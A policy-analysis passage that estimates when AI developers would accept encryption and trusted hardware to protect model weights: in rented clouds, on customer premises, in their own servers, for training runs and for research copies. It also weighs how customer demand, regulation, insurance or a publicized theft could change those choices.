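The most demanding written commitments already point toward encryption and trusted hardware. In 2024, Google DeepMind's highest security level required weights to be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", as quoted by elsiejang1, meaning that even several people acting together should not normally be able to reach them. Limits on staff access can't achieve that while administrators can read the servers' memory. But the framework tied the requirement to future capabilities, so it did not commit the company to running existing models this way.

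### What developers would probably accept in each case

Developers who rent cloud computing will probably accept encryption and trusted hardware for their most valuable models on Nvidia GPUs, provided throughput falls by less than 10%. The hardware exists, and it protects the weights from the cloud company's staff, whom the developer neither hires nor supervises. The case for it is stronger at overseas sites, where the developer knows less about the staff. Developers are unlikely to give up TPUs or Trainium to get this protection, so for the next few years the cloud companies' own safeguards will have to protect the weights on those chips.

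Developers are most likely to accept the costs when the model runs on a customer's premises, because without protection they have to hand over readable weights or refuse the sale. The customer usually buys the hardware too, so it pays for the slowdown. A customer that needs the model inside its own building may tolerate a performance loss of 20 percent or more. Developers should still withhold their most dangerous models.

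Standard tools for this kind of deployment are at an early stage. The security company OPAQUE has published an open format that ties weights to approved hardware. But Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, not attestations from real chips.

Developers will probably adopt TEEs gradually on the servers they run themselves, starting with models that have dangerous abilities or need privacy protection for customers. The benefit is smaller there than in a rented cloud because the developer already controls the building and staff. If the performance loss is 3 percent, a developer that takes state-backed hackers seriously should accept it for those models. If the loss is 20 percent, the developer would get more security by spending the money on cheaper measures first. Developers that use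 chips from several makers probably won't protect their whole fleet with TEEs until the other chip makers offer native support.

Developers will probably refuse to put large training runs in TEEs for now. The slowdown on thousands of GPUs is still unknown, so a developer would risk months of delay on its most important project. Developers are more likely to start with short fine-tuning runs on especially sensitive data, where a 30 percent slowdown adds only hours or days.

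Developers are least likely to accept encryption and trusted hardware for daily research. They will more likely keep unencrypted research copies of the weights on isolated networks and move routine work, such as standard safety tests, behind a hardened interface, even though the research copies would then be easier to steal than the protected ones.

### What could change these judgements

Customer demand could quickly make developers more willing to accept the costs. If large customers required attested hardware, a developer would compare its cost with the value of their contracts. For example, contracts that earned $500 million a year in profit would easily cover the $262 million in the 20 percent case. Demand also influences chip makers, as the origin of Nvidia's protected mode shows. But customers will ask for protection for their prompts, which a developer can provide without protecting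 the weights.

Regulation could address the harm that developers don't pay for. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. If electricity makes up a tenth of the $1 billion fleet's yearly cost, a discount of about 31 percent would pay for the hardware in the 3 percent case. Even free electricity would cover less than half of the hardware cost in the 20 percent case. Permission to build a data centre a year earlier could be worth far more.

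Brundage also suggests tax incentives for chip companies and that governments consider confidential computing when they award contracts. A binding rule would need a technical standard, and elsiejang1 found in early 2026 that the hardware security guidance from America's standards agency, NIST, covered TEEs on CPUs but not on accelerators. The American government already asks for security measures in its programme for exporting AI systems, so it could apply such a standard there before any general law does. A poorly written rule might only require a product with "confidential computing" in its name, and not address key release or research copies.

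Insurance would probably have a smaller effect. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of losses from theft and puts the yearly risk at 2 percent, for an expected payout of $20 million a year. If TEEs halved the risk, the insurer could lower the premium by about $10 million, which is less than a third of the cost of the extra hardware in the 3 percent case. Insurers also have no record of past thefts to help them estimate the benefit, so they might require only the cheaper measures.

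A publicly known theft would have the largest effect, because it would change what every developer believes about its own risk. Suppose a developer raises its estimate of its yearly theft risk from 2 to 10 percent after a competitor's weights are stolen. If TEEs halve the risk and a theft would cost $5 billion, their value rises from $50 million to $250 million a year, nearly enough to justify a 20 percent throughput loss. The response would also depend on how the weights were stolen. An attack through a cloud company's hypervisor would give developers good reason to buy protected servers, but if a researcher had walked out with a readable copy, they would spend the money on controlling research access instead.
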